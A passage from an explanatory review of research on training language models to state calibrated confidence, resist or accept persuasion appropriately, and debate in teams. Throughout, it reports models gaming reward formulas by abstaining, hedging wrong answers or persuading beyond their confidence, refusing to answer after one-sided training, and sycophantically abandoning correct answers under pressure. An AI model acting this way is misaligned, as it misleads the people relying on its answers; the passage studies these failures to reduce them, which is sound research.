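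Damani and colleagues had earlier proposed combining one point for a right answer with a single Brier penalty. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so improving the answer always increases it. Doubling the penalty makes the expected reward negative whenever p is below 1/2, and the model then does better to give up and report zero confidence. Consistent with this, the model lost half of its accuracy on hard HotpotQA questions and about a sixth on easy ones. However, the doubled penalty did almost no harm on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems. The formula shows when giving up would earn more reward, but not whether training will lead the model to do it.

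The hybrid's result is harder to explain. Its expected reward also rises with p, but on DeepMath its accuracy on easy problems was 33%, compared with 53% under the plain correctness reward. This is an exception to Tan and colleagues' statement that accuracy under all rewards of this kind was largely similar to accuracy under the correctness reward. One possible reason is that the hybrid offers very little for a difficult attempt, so the training signal may be too weak even though the reward favors honest effort in theory. A 30% chance of being right is worth 0.05 under the hybrid, 0.09 under the single Brier penalty and 0.30 under the correctness reward.

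The quiz with a penalty for wrong answers and the Brier score are closely related. Imagine playing the quiz at every threshold t from 0 to 1, answering whenever t is below the stated confidence and abstaining otherwise. If each round has weight 2(1 − t), the total reward is

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer, and

−∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c² for a wrong one.

This is the reward with expected value p² in the table. Tan and colleagues prove that with any continuous non-negative weighting for which the integral is finite, neither misreporting confidence nor answering wrongly on purpose can raise the expected reward. A developer can therefore put more weight on the thresholds that matter most in an application. The Brier score penalises a confidence 0.2 too high exactly as much as one 0.2 too low, but other weightings penalise one more than the other. The models that Tan and colleagues trained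 mostly leaned in the direction with the smaller penalty.

### Numbers attached to sentences

A long answer may contain both well-known facts and guesses, so a single confidence score for the whole answer is not very useful. *LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to state its confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model, rather than a listener, compares each sentence with retrieved evidence and scores its factuality. A logarithmic reward then measures how well the stated confidence matches that score.

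Zhang and colleagues trained one version by reinforcement learning and another with DPO. Each DPO preference pair contains the same sentences twice, once with the fact-checker's scores as the confidences and once with other, random numbers. Because the text is identical, the model cannot learn from these pairs to write false sentences that are easy to score. It could learn this from reinforcement learning, because a logarithmic reward alone would give a false sentence marked 0 as much reward as a true one marked 10. When Tan and colleagues used a logarithmic reward alone, accuracy collapsed. Zhang and colleagues report that their models' factual accuracy held up, perhaps because they also rewarded informativeness and penalised drift from the starting model.

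On questions about topics from real chatbot conversations, the version of Llama-3-8B trained by reinforcement learning had a Brier penalty of 0.06 (lower is better). LUQ, a method that samples several answers and checks whether they agree, had 0.145 and took about 20 times as long in a test with another model. Asking the untrained model for its confidence gave 0.108, but its stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the factuality scores, compared with 0.57 for LUQ and 0.63 for the trained model.

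Zhang and colleagues also tried rewards based on the plain and squared distance between confidence and factuality. All of these rewards brought confidence closer to factuality, but the logarithmic one worked best. The plain distance's partial success is somewhat surprising, because it gives the wrong incentive for sentences that are simply true or false, as in the 70% example. This may well be partly because the fact-checker gives graded scores. If it reliably gives a sentence 7 out of 10, reporting 7 is the best choice under any of these rewards.

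### Scoring what a reader concludes

Confidence can also appear within the text of a long answer, where it affects what the reader believes. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) reward a model based on the forecast that a simulated reader makes after reading its answer. A commercial language model turns a TriviaQA question into a request for a paragraph on the topic. The model being trained, based on Llama 2 7B, writes the paragraph. The reader receives the paragraph and the original question, and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

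One question was what Hiram Percy Maxim, the inventor of the car muffler, invented for guns. The right answer is a silencer. A comparison model trained only for factual accuracy answered that it was the Maxim machine gun, so a reader who trusted it would give the silencer almost no probability. The model trained with the reader gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. If the reader adopts these probabilities, the speaker's reward is ln(0.25), or about −1.4, which is poor but much better than the score for leaving out the right answer.

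The reward also avoids the weakness of scoring confidence alone. The speaker scores well only if the reader assigns probability to the right answer, so a deliberately wrong answer with a hedge gets little reward, and so does abstaining. In LACIE, by contrast, training made abstention much more common.

Band and colleagues train the speaker in two stages. They first sample many paragraphs on each topic from the untrained model and have another language model merge them into one, which states confidence in each claim according to how often it appears. If 90% of the paragraphs make the same claim, the merged paragraph expresses about 90% confidence in it. The speaker trains on these merged paragraphs and then by reinforcement learning with the reader's forecasts.

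Running a large language model as the reader for every paragraph would take a lot of compute, so two smaller models imitate it. One extracts the possible answers from the paragraph, and the other assigns a probability to each. The second model scores each answer separately, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1. Without a correction, the speaker could raise its reward by making every answer sound likely. Band and colleagues add a penalty for totals that differ from 1 and prove that this makes the reward strictly proper again. They also penalise the speaker for drifting from its starting point, to limit how far it can exploit errors in the imitation reader.

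The table compares the results with those of the model trained only for factual accuracy. Both human and simulated readers had instructions to ignore what they already knew. For the biographies, which were not part of training, language models checked each claim separately.

| Model | Human readers: accuracy / calibration error | Simulated reader: accuracy / calibration error | Biographies: accuracy / calibration error |
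|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for factual accuracy | 60% / 0.40 | 63% / 0.37 | 40% / 0.60 |
| Trained on merged texts | 57% / 0.16 | 61% / 0.17 | 44% / 0.30 |
| Then trained with the reader | 60% / 0.12 | 65% / 0.11 | 47% / 0.27 |

The improvement with human readers is large, but the comparison with the model trained on factual accuracy makes it look larger. That model's calibration error is almost exactly 100% minus its accuracy, so readers were practically certain of whatever they read. This is to be expected, since they had been told to ignore their own knowledge and the text contained no hedges. Most of the improvement was also present before the reader's forecasts were used in training. Adding the forecasts reduced the error with human readers from 0.16 to 0.12, and the 95% intervals overlap slightly. With the simulated reader, the error fell from 0.17 to 0.11, which is a clear improvement.

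GPT-4 came close without any training. With eight merged texts as examples in its prompt, it had a calibration error of 0.12 with the simulated reader, and its accuracy was much higher, at 80%. The rise in accuracy on biographies also calls for some caution, because Band and colleagues attribute it to vaguer claims, which are more often true. For example, one biography ends by saying the model is certain that its subject is a talented actress and singer.

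### Adding the listener's probability to correctness

Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, use a listener's probability as a graded reward, though for a different purpose. Their speaker is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. It sees two generated images for one prompt, reasons about them in writing and predicts which one people preferred. The listener is a frozen copy of the model from before training. It sees the same images and the reasoning but not the final choice, and gives a probability q to the image that people actually preferred. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the reward is

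0.5 × (1 if the choice is right, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × max(0, q − 0.5).

A right choice earns 0.70 if its reasoning brings the listener's confidence to 0.9, and 0.55 if it leaves that confidence at 0.6. The part of the payoff that depends on the listener is at most 0.25, so it cannot outweigh the answer key, which here consists of human votes.

Adding the listener barely changed accuracy on the ImageReward test set, from 67.2% to 67.4%. It helped more on images from newer generators, raising accuracy from 72% to 76% on the 5,139 pairs with the clearest votes. According to another language model, the share of replies in which the reasoning contradicted the choice fell from 10.1% to 8.3%. When Gambashidze and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a fixed sentence saying that the model had finished thinking, accuracy fell from 76% to 70% for the model trained with the listener. It did not fall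 for the model trained without the listener, so the listener's reward made the choice depend more on the written reasoning.

The same reward would not teach a speaker to convey the right confidence. Suppose the left image has a 70% chance of being the one people prefer. The speaker's reasoning favors it and leads the listener to assign it a probability s above 0.5. If people preferred the left image, the listener's term is s − 0.5. If they preferred the right image, the term is zero, however strongly the reasoning misled the listener. The expected value is 0.7 × (s − 0.5), which is highest when s is 1, so the term rewards the speaker for being as persuasive as it can, even when it is unsure. Gambashidze and colleagues describe the listener's score as calibrated, but this formula does not make it calibrated. A graded reaction needs a proper scoring rule to teach calibration.

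### When a number is enough

A stated number is enough when the person or program using the answer acts on the number alone. For example, a program might delete every sentence with a confidence below 7. Zhang and colleagues prefer numbers to phrases because software can easily read and filter them. If a fact-checker or answer key can score the content, a simulated listener is unnecessary and adds computation and errors of its own.

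People read the whole reply, including its tone and any invented backstory. If two replies give the same answer with 60% confidence but one adds a backstory, people will probably find the one with the backstory more convincing. A reward based only on the stated confidence and the answer key gives both the same score. Only a judge that reads the whole reply can detect the difference, or assess a reply that doesn't state its confidence as a number.

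Training on numbers can also improve wording somewhat. Li and colleagues' model, trained only on percentages, hedged more accurately in words too, but only in a test where the prompt asked it to express its uncertainty. Band and colleagues' results provide little evidence about implicit cues because, as they acknowledge, many of their model's confidence statements are unambiguous percentages. A reader who forecasts probabilities rewards precision, and percentages are the most precise way to express confidence. The evidence that training with a listener changes tone and detail therefore comes mainly from LACIE.

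LACIE's listener already produces a probability before the threshold turns it into acceptance or rejection. In reinforcement learning, a developer could use that probability, the induced confidence, in place of c in the reward with expected value p². The reward would then take tone and detail into account, distinguish 70% from 95%, and give the speaker no reason to answer wrongly on purpose. But it would calibrate the speaker only to that listener. If the listener model takes "fairly sure" to mean 90% and people take it to mean 70%, the speaker will learn to use the phrase for answers that are right 90% of the time, and people will trust those answers too little.

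## Training a model when to keep its answer and when to change it

When a conversation partner objects to a model's answer, the model has to decide whether the objection is a reason to change it. Language models are often bad at this. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) asked Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, 1,000 trivia questions and responded to every answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" Accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, although the challenge contained no argument.

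Training a model never to give in would prevent this, but would also make it reject corrections. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore distinguish negative persuasion, in which a partner talks the model out of a right answer, from positive persuasion, in which the partner talks it out of a wrong one. Their method, persuasion-balanced training, uses conversations between two models to teach a third to resist negative persuasion and accept positive persuasion.

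### Branching conversations

The chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B produce the conversations. Using two different models makes the answers more varied. Each model first answers a TriviaQA question without seeing the other's answer. This step proved necessary because a model that could see its partner's answer generally adopted it, even when it would have answered differently on its own.

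The models then see the conversation so far and alternate between the roles of persuader and persuadee. Three prompts tell the persuader to argue from logic, from emotion or from its own supposed expertise. All three state that its answer is right and its partner's is wrong. The persuadee has two prompts. One tells it to always disagree and never change its answer, even if that means introducing an error. The other describes its partner as an expert who is always right. The model writes a separate reply for each prompt, so the conversation branches at every turn. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

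Few people would argue the way these prompts demand, but the extreme instructions make it likely that the same point in a conversation gets both a reply that keeps its answer and one that changes it, regardless of which answer is right. Human partners could hardly supply such data, because someone who has heard one reply cannot forget it and react afresh to another. A model can restart from the same point any number of times.

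### Scoring a turn

Mistral-7B extracts the answer from each turn, and a program checks it against the answer key. A turn's score is

s(turn) = correct(turn) + the sum of s over all replies to it,

where correct(turn) is 1 if the turn's answer is right and 0 otherwise. The calculation starts at the ends of the branches and works backwards.

Suppose Mistral and Llama are asked what year Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley. Mistral first answers 1931, which is correct, and Llama answers 1998. The table shows three ways Mistral might continue, with made-up replies from Llama.

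| Mistral's next turn | Its own point | Answers in Llama's replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was 1931." | 1 | 1931 and 1931 | 3 |
| "Then perhaps it was 1980." | 0 | 1931 and 1998 | 1 |
| "You're right, it was 1998." | 0 | none, because the models agree | 0 |

Any two turns with different scores can form a preference pair, in which the higher-scoring turn is preferred. In this example, the pairs teach the model to keep its answer of 1931. Counting later answers also gives credit to a turn such as "I disagree", which states no answer but may lead to a correct one.

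Before comparing two turns, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues use Llama-3.1-8B to check whether the turns give different answers. If both turns give 1931 in different words, their scores could still differ because of how the partner happened to reply, and training on that pair would teach the model nothing about when to change its answer.

### A flaw in the sum

A turn that correctly accepts the partner's answer can score at most 1 because agreement ends the branch, whereas a turn that prolongs the dispute can score higher.

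Suppose the openings are reversed, so that Mistral starts with 1998 and Llama with 1931. If Mistral accepts the correction, it scores 1 and the branch ends. If it insists on 1998, it scores nothing for its own answer, but Llama, as persuader, then writes three replies, each under a prompt that says Llama's answer is right. If all three replies repeat 1931, Mistral's turn scores 3. The resulting pair ranks insisting on a wrong answer above accepting a correct one, and two correct replies from Llama would be enough to produce the same ranking.

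No adjustment for branch length or the number of replies appears in the method's description or its appendices. One simple adjustment would be to divide each score by the number of turns counted. Accepting the correction would then score 1/1, and insisting on 1998 would score 3/4. In the first example, keeping 1931 would score 3/3, still higher than the 1/3 for switching to 1980.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues do not report how many pairs the formula ordered the wrong way. The problem affects only turns before the last, because the last turn has no replies to add. The formula may be part of the reason that pairs favoring resistance outnumbered pairs favoring a change of answer. When one model is right and the other is wrong, the first should keep its answer and the second should change it, so one might expect roughly equal numbers of the two kinds of pair.

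### Balancing and training

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some of the resistance pairs so that resistance and acceptance counted equally. After filtering, they had 3,554 training pairs, about a quarter as many as LACIE used. They first trained the model for 240 steps on the better turn of each pair as ordinary text, and then trained it on the full pairs with DPO. For comparison, they also trained one version only on pairs that favor resistance and another only on pairs that favor acceptance.

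Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-70B on the same conversations between the small models. They call this weak-to-strong generalization, meaning that a stronger model learns from weaker ones. The term fits only loosely, because the answer key determined which turns were right, and the small models supplied only the wording and the mistakes. A preference for the correct answer, such as 1931 over 1998, is useful for training a model of any size, so this method avoids a problem with LACIE, where Mistral's mistakes could teach a larger model to doubt its correct answers.

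### Results in both directions

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built a test set from new conversations. In half of the examples, the model's side of the conversation has given a right answer and the partner proposes a wrong one. In the other half, the model's side has given a wrong answer and the partner proposes the right one. The table below gives the percentage of right answers kept, the percentage of wrong answers corrected and the overall accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

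| Model | Untrained | Resistance only | Acceptance only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25 / 66 / 45 | 65 / 22 / 44 | 21 / 63 / 42 | 53 / 59 / 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 / 59 / 43 | 55 / 19 / 37 | 28 / 57 / 43 | 62 / 60 / 61 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 / 62 / 58 | 51 / 14 / 32 | 42 / 66 / 54 | 80 / 69 / 75 |

A model that never changed its answer would score 100 for resisting wrong proposals, 0 for accepting right ones and 50 overall. A model that always adopted its partner's answer would also score 50 overall. To score well above 50, a model must distinguish right proposals from wrong ones. Balanced training raised the 70B model's overall score from 58.0% to 74.6%, and both component scores improved. Mistral improved mostly by resisting more wrong proposals, and it accepted somewhat fewer corrections than before.

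Balanced training also made the 70B model harder to misinform. In a test where an adversary argues for a false answer over several rounds, the share of questions on which the model adopted the false answer fell from 60.8% to 22.7%. Training on resistance alone reduced it further, to 15.1%, as expected because the test contains no valid corrections. The share fell less for the smaller models, from 54% to 38% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 44% to 42% for Mistral-7B.

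The balanced 70B model had an accuracy of 73.2% before it was asked "Are you sure?" and 73.4% afterwards. These figures show only that any losses and gains cancelled out, so the model may still have changed some answers in each direction, although Stengel-Eskin and colleagues say that the training completely eliminated flipflopping. For Llama-3.1-8B, the training lowered accuracy before any challenge from 61.6% to 54.7%, but after the challenge the trained model was still more accurate than the untrained one, at 52.4% compared with 34.4%.

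The balanced 70B model also did better in discussions with a weaker teammate, where it has to persuade as well as listen.

### Why training in one direction fails

In every resistance pair, the better turn rejects the partner's proposal. A model can satisfy all of these pairs by rejecting every proposal, regardless of which answer is right. It can satisfy acceptance pairs just as easily by adopting every proposal. If the data contain both kinds of pair, neither habit satisfies them all, and the model has to find some feature that distinguishes the two situations.

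Much as this predicts, the small models trained on resistance alone kept far more right answers and corrected far fewer wrong ones. Training on acceptance alone had little effect on either, presumably because these models already gave way so often. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues write that it generally improved acceptance, but in their results it did so only for the 70B model.

After resistance-only training, the 70B model scored 32.2%. A model that never changed its answer would score 50%, so stubbornness alone cannot explain the result. In some runs, the model ended up refusing to answer questions at all. Its average accuracy on trivia fell to 44% even before anyone challenged it, with a standard deviation of 28 points between runs. The cause is uncertain, but DPO allows this outcome because it rewards the gap in likelihood between the better and the worse turn. A model can therefore do well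 in training by becoming very unlikely to abandon its answer, without becoming any more likely to produce the right one, and a model that refuses to answer has no answer to abandon.

### What decides whether the model changes its answer

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues looked for the signal that the model had learned to use. They took disputes in which Llama-3.1-8B, after balanced training, had either kept its answer exactly or switched to its partner's. They then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. The measurements were

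- the probabilities that the model gave to its own answer and to its partner's;
- how much its answers varied when the untrained model answered the question 20 times;
- how confident each side sounded, measured with LACIE's listener;
- whether the partner's answer was right.

The formula predicted 96.4% of the decisions correctly, and 95.9% when it used only the two probabilities. No other measurement had a statistically significant effect. The weights on the logarithms of the two probabilities were equal and opposite (0.36 and −0.36), so the prediction depended roughly on their ratio. The model changed its answer when it gave the partner's answer a higher probability than its own.

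The 96% result may be less striking than it looks. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured each probability by having the model complete the words "Final answer:", but they do not say whether the prompt included the dispute. If it did, the probabilities already reflected the partner's arguments and were almost the same as the decision. They also analysed only the trained model, so the untrained model may have followed the same rule, but less consistently.

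Unsurprisingly, the partner's tone had no clear effect. The partners in the training conversations were small models without LACIE training, so their tone carried little useful information. The team's two methods are therefore mismatched, since LACIE teaches a speaker to convey reliability through its tone, but a listener trained on these conversations apparently ignores tone. A model would probably need to train with a well-calibrated partner to benefit from one.

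### When the wrong answer seems more plausible

Comparing plausibility works when the model tends to give right answers a higher probability than wrong ones. This requires less than knowing the answer, since a model may recognise a right answer that it could not have produced. But the comparison fails on questions where the model rates a wrong answer as more plausible. If its training text linked Bentley and Rolls-Royce with 1998 far more often than with 1931, it might rate 1998 as the more plausible date. It would then drop 1931 when challenged and reject 1931 when corrected, and the quality of the partner's argument would make little difference.

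There is a sign of this in the part of the misinformation test that uses TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. On these questions, balanced training raised the share of false answers that Mistral-7B adopted from 31% to 55%. The share also rose for Llama-3.1-8B, from 33% to 45%, although its runs varied widely. For the 70B model, it fell from 38% to 28%. Misconceptions are wrong answers that seem plausible, and the smaller models probably know less that would contradict them. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues do not test this explanation.

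The training conversations also gave the models little reason to listen to arguments. The prompts told both partners to argue for their answers whether or not the answers were true, and neither partner could consult a source, whereas a person who corrects a model may have the document open.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) relies even more on what the model already believes, and rewards it without an answer key. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, each with an answer and a guess at how the rest of the group will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. On true-or-false questions, training with this reward reduced the share of answers that the model changed under pressure from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. The reward can return a model to its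 own belief when a user pushes it away, but it does not measure whether that belief is right. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions concern the model's belief rather than the correct answer.

### Later tests of both directions

A useful measure is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects minus the share of right answers that it abandons. A model that changes right and wrong answers at the same rate scores zero, whether it always gives in or never does. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports this difference for several styles of rebuttal. Casual, assertive rebuttals persuaded models most often, 84.5% of the time, but models changed their answers at nearly the same rate whether they had been right or wrong.

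In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested balanced training on harder material. They put Llama-3.1-8B through three rounds of argument about two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on academic and professional knowledge and the other on safety topics such as misinformation and toxic language. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, wrote the arguments in advance, along with ideal replies that either refuted or accepted them, so the arguments could not be adapted to Llama's replies. The table shows how often the model abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones.

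| Training | Knowledge: abandoned / corrected | Difference | Safety: abandoned / corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% / 99% | 2 | 94% / 72% | −23 |
| Resistance only | 7% / 14% | 8 | 1% / 1% | 1 |
| Balanced | 74% / 89% | 16 | 14% / 70% | 56 |

Resistance-only training again produced a model that hardly ever changed its answer. Balanced training worked well on the safety questions, but on the knowledge questions the model still gave up about three-quarters of its right answers. This fits the idea that the model decides by plausibility. After balanced training, it answered 89% of the safety questions correctly before any argument, but only 38% of the knowledge questions, so on the latter it had little basis for deciding which of two answers was right.

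*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents SMART, a method that changes how a model reasons before it replies. A tree search explores different chains of reasoning, rather than different turns of a conversation. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct final answers and the reasoning steps that reduce uncertainty about the right answer. When a user challenged their correct answers, the three small models in the study had accuracies of 12% to 18% without this training and 50% to 60% with it.

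To check whether training made models reject valid corrections, Beigi and colleagues took 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly and had a user suggest the right answer while adding "I am not sure". Models trained only to disagree with false claims accepted 27% to 47% of these corrections, while models trained with SMART accepted 65% to 80%. Prompting a model to think step by step gave similar acceptance rates, 61% to 75%, but left it almost unable to resist false challenges. Beigi and colleagues report no result for untreated models, so the test does not show how much SMART reduced acceptance of corrections, if at all.

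SMART's training examples all teach the model to resist, since each contains either a right answer that is challenged or a question with a false claim in it. The trained models still accepted corrections at high rates, which suggests that one-sided examples do less damage if the reward also covers the reasoning. Models trained on reasoning with a reward only for the final answer accepted 36% to 50% of corrections, so reasoning alone does not seem to be enough.

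### The length of the reply

How much a model may write before giving its final answer also affects whether a challenge lowers its accuracy. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had small open models answer multiple-choice questions, challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let them reply freely before giving a final answer. With replies of at most 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. After the challenge, its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points with the shorter limit, which was within the margin of error, and rose by 5.7 with the longer one.

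Let a be the model's accuracy before the challenge, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong ones it corrects. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive when a is less than c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B, this threshold is 59% with short replies and 76% with long ones. The model's accuracy before the challenge was 66%, so the same question harmed it in one case and helped it in the other. A model with a higher accuracy has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix, so it needs a better ratio of corrections to mistakes.

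Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked for replies of one or two sentences and allowed at most 80 tokens in most conversations. Their models therefore learned to decide with almost no room for reasoning, and the tests mostly imposed the same limit. With so little room, a model may be able to do little more than compare how plausible two answers are. Lee's results suggest that the short replies caused part of the untrained model's weakness, but they cannot show how much, because the two studies used different models and questions. Nobody appears to have repeated persuasion-balanced training with long replies.

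Lee also tried to stop Qwen3-4B from abandoning right answers by changing its internal activations while it answered without reasoning. The strongest setting reduced the rate of abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee then applied the change only where the first answer was judged right, with the option of pushing the model towards a new answer elsewhere. Accuracy rose by 6.9 points when Lee used the answer key to judge the first answers, but by at most 0.4 points when Lee used the model's own signals. Those signals predicted whether an answer was right fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but not well enough to decide when the model should keep its answer.

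### Where the tendency to give in comes from

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that models' tendency to give in mostly arises before preference training. Replacing human annotators with simulated partners may therefore not remove the main cause. They tested three families of open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training, on three benchmarks, giving nine comparisons. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

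One of the benchmarks measures how often a model gives up a right answer after a rebuttal. The base models, trained only on ordinary text, did this most often in all three families, at rates of 59% to 78%. Later training reduced the rates to between 43% and 68%. These rates are consistent with the theorem in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which gives the condition under which preference training makes a trait more common. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this increase is often small compared with the tendency already in the base model.

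They acknowledge that human preferences may have influenced these models indirectly, because much of the text used to teach them to converse came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training. Either way, a developer who only stops using human annotators should not expect the problem to disappear, and the training data still have to teach the model when to keep its answer.

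### Whether resistance makes a model harder to correct

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that resistance could make models less controllable, or "stubborn". In their test, balanced training mostly avoided this. The 70B model corrected 69% of its wrong answers, up from 62% before training, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed at about 60%. Only Mistral-7B became harder to correct, falling from 66% to 59%. But the partner in this test only argues, whereas people who correct a model often have evidence.

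Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They challenged right answers without giving a reason, and followed wrong answers with a reference note that supported the right one. They then used DPO to train four small open models on four datasets. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama-3.1-8B only to resist challenges made it abandon right answers 33 percentage points less often, but also made it use the evidence to correct wrong answers 54 points less often. Training on both kinds of example made it abandon right answers 26 points less often without harming its use of evidence.

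Balanced data worked less well for Ma and colleagues, who still found a trade-off in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The worst case was Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in before training and often gave in more afterward. Even before training, all four models were 7 to 15 points less likely to use a note when the user presented it as a personal opinion. A user with good evidence is therefore already at a disadvantage, and training models to distrust users could make this worse.

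The trade-off also appears in much larger models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models adopt an answer asserted by a user or by an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. Half of the assertions corrected a mistake by the model, and the other half were wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the credible source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. If the two halves count equally, Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the credible sources' corrections, and Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of their wrong answers.

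Adopting a wrong answer from a reliable source isn't necessarily a failure. Shapira and colleagues argue that one should judge a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, since even good sources are sometimes wrong. By that standard, grading against an answer key is imperfect, because it marks a turn as bad if the model accepts a well-supported claim that happens to be false, and as good if the model accepts an unsupported claim that happens to be true.

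The objection is therefore strongest for true corrections that the model rates as unlikely, such as news from after its training or a surprising fact from a specialist. Persuasion-balanced training gives a model no practice with these because neither partner in the conversations can present evidence. A developer could give one partner a document to quote, vary how reliable its source is, and include questions whose right answers the model rates as unlikely. The model would then have to weigh the evidence against its own estimate of how likely the answer is to earn the reward.

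## Training models to work in teams of unequal strength

When two language models discuss a question, the team's accuracy can depend on which of them answers first. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-70B with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, without instructions on how to handle disagreement. If the 8B model answered first, the discussion raised its accuracy to the 70B model's level. If the 70B model answered first, the 8B model worsened its answers, and accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower.

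### Why the order matters

As in the training conversations, both models first answer independently, and the discussion ends as soon as they agree. The model that answered first also takes the third turn, so it is the first to reconsider its answer in light of its partner's. If it switches to its partner's answer, the discussion ends and the partner never has to reconsider.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues express the loss as a share of the initial accuracy gap between the two models, so 100% would mean losing the stronger model's whole advantage. The share was 82.1% for the untrained pair, 50.8% when the 70B model had trained only on accepting persuasion, and 17.8% after balanced training. The 8B model stayed untrained throughout. Average accuracy over the two orders rose from 71.7% to about 74%. Training on resistance alone made the 70B model less accurate than its partner.

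Balanced training seems to have protected the 70B model without helping it learn much from its partner. When it answered first, it still scored 2.1 points lower in the team than it did alone.

The researchers then tested the same models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of common-sense reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy of the two team members after discussion.

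| 70B model | 8B answers first | 70B answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.5% | 73.2% |
| Balanced training | 77.7% | 78.5% |

Training on trivia nearly removed the effect of order on a different kind of question, but it did not raise the best score. Three of the four results are also higher than the 70B model's accuracy of 73% to 75% before discussion. Yes-or-no questions may make such gains easier, because when two models disagree, one must be right. The models may also have improved just by thinking again, and the experiment has no control for that.

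### Dividing the credit

Persuasion-balanced training trains one model at a time. A more direct way to train a team is to give every member a point when the final answer is right. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared reward of this kind, but it trains two small controllers and leaves the debating models unchanged. One controller selects which of the other models' replies each model sees, and the other sets how random each model's next reply will be.

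A shared point is a crude signal for training the debating models. A member earns nothing for a sound argument if the others ignore it, and earns full credit when a partner succeeds without its help.

Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *ACC-Collab*, instead reward each turn by the chance that it leads to success. Their team consists of an actor, which answers the question, and a critic, which comments on the answer. The reward for a turn z is

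r(z) = P(the actor's final answer is right, given the question and z).

The procedure estimates it by running one more round several times from that point and counting how often the actor is right. Suppose an ordinary comment from the critic leads to a right answer in 4 of 10 trials, and a second comment, written with the right answer in the critic's prompt, does so in 8 of 10. If the difference of 0.4 exceeds a set threshold, the two comments form a preference pair for DPO, with the second preferred. The procedure also has the models write replies that steer towards a wrong answer, which can serve as the rejected reply in a pair.

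This reward is a probability, so it does not grow with the number of turns and gives no advantage to prolonging a dispute, whereas the score in persuasion-balanced training can. One possible drawback is that a critic with the answer in its prompt can write more confidently than will be justified later, when it no longer has the answer.

Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, give each member credit for its own answer and for the answers that follow. A verifier, a model trained to estimate the probability that an answer is right, scores every answer. The reward is the expected value of

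(v + γ·m₁ + γ²·m₂ + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …),

where v is the score of the member's current answer, m₁ is the average score of all members' answers one turn later, m₂ is the average two turns later, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later turns count. With one turn left and γ = 1, an answer that scores only 0.2 but leads to an average of 0.7 earns 0.45. The same answer followed by an average of 0.3 earns 0.25. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps longer discussions from earning more.

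Park and colleagues also tried extra rewards for changing an answer for the better. A member gets a bonus for correcting itself and a penalty of the same size for abandoning a right answer. The size depends on whether the majority is right. Further bonuses and penalties depend on whether the majority moves towards or away from the right answer after the member's turn.

With a bonus for following a correct majority, members abandoned a right answer that the majority shared in 2.7% of cases, down from 5.3%. The bonus for correcting oneself against a wrong majority had almost no effect, judging by the published shares of each kind of change. The bonuses for influencing others shifted the balance between good and bad changes by about 0.3 points at most, if one outlying entry is a misprint. Park and colleagues report larger relative improvements, but their summary columns do not match their own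 definitions. So there is little evidence that rewarding persuasion separately adds much to a reward that already counts later answers.

### Training the members together

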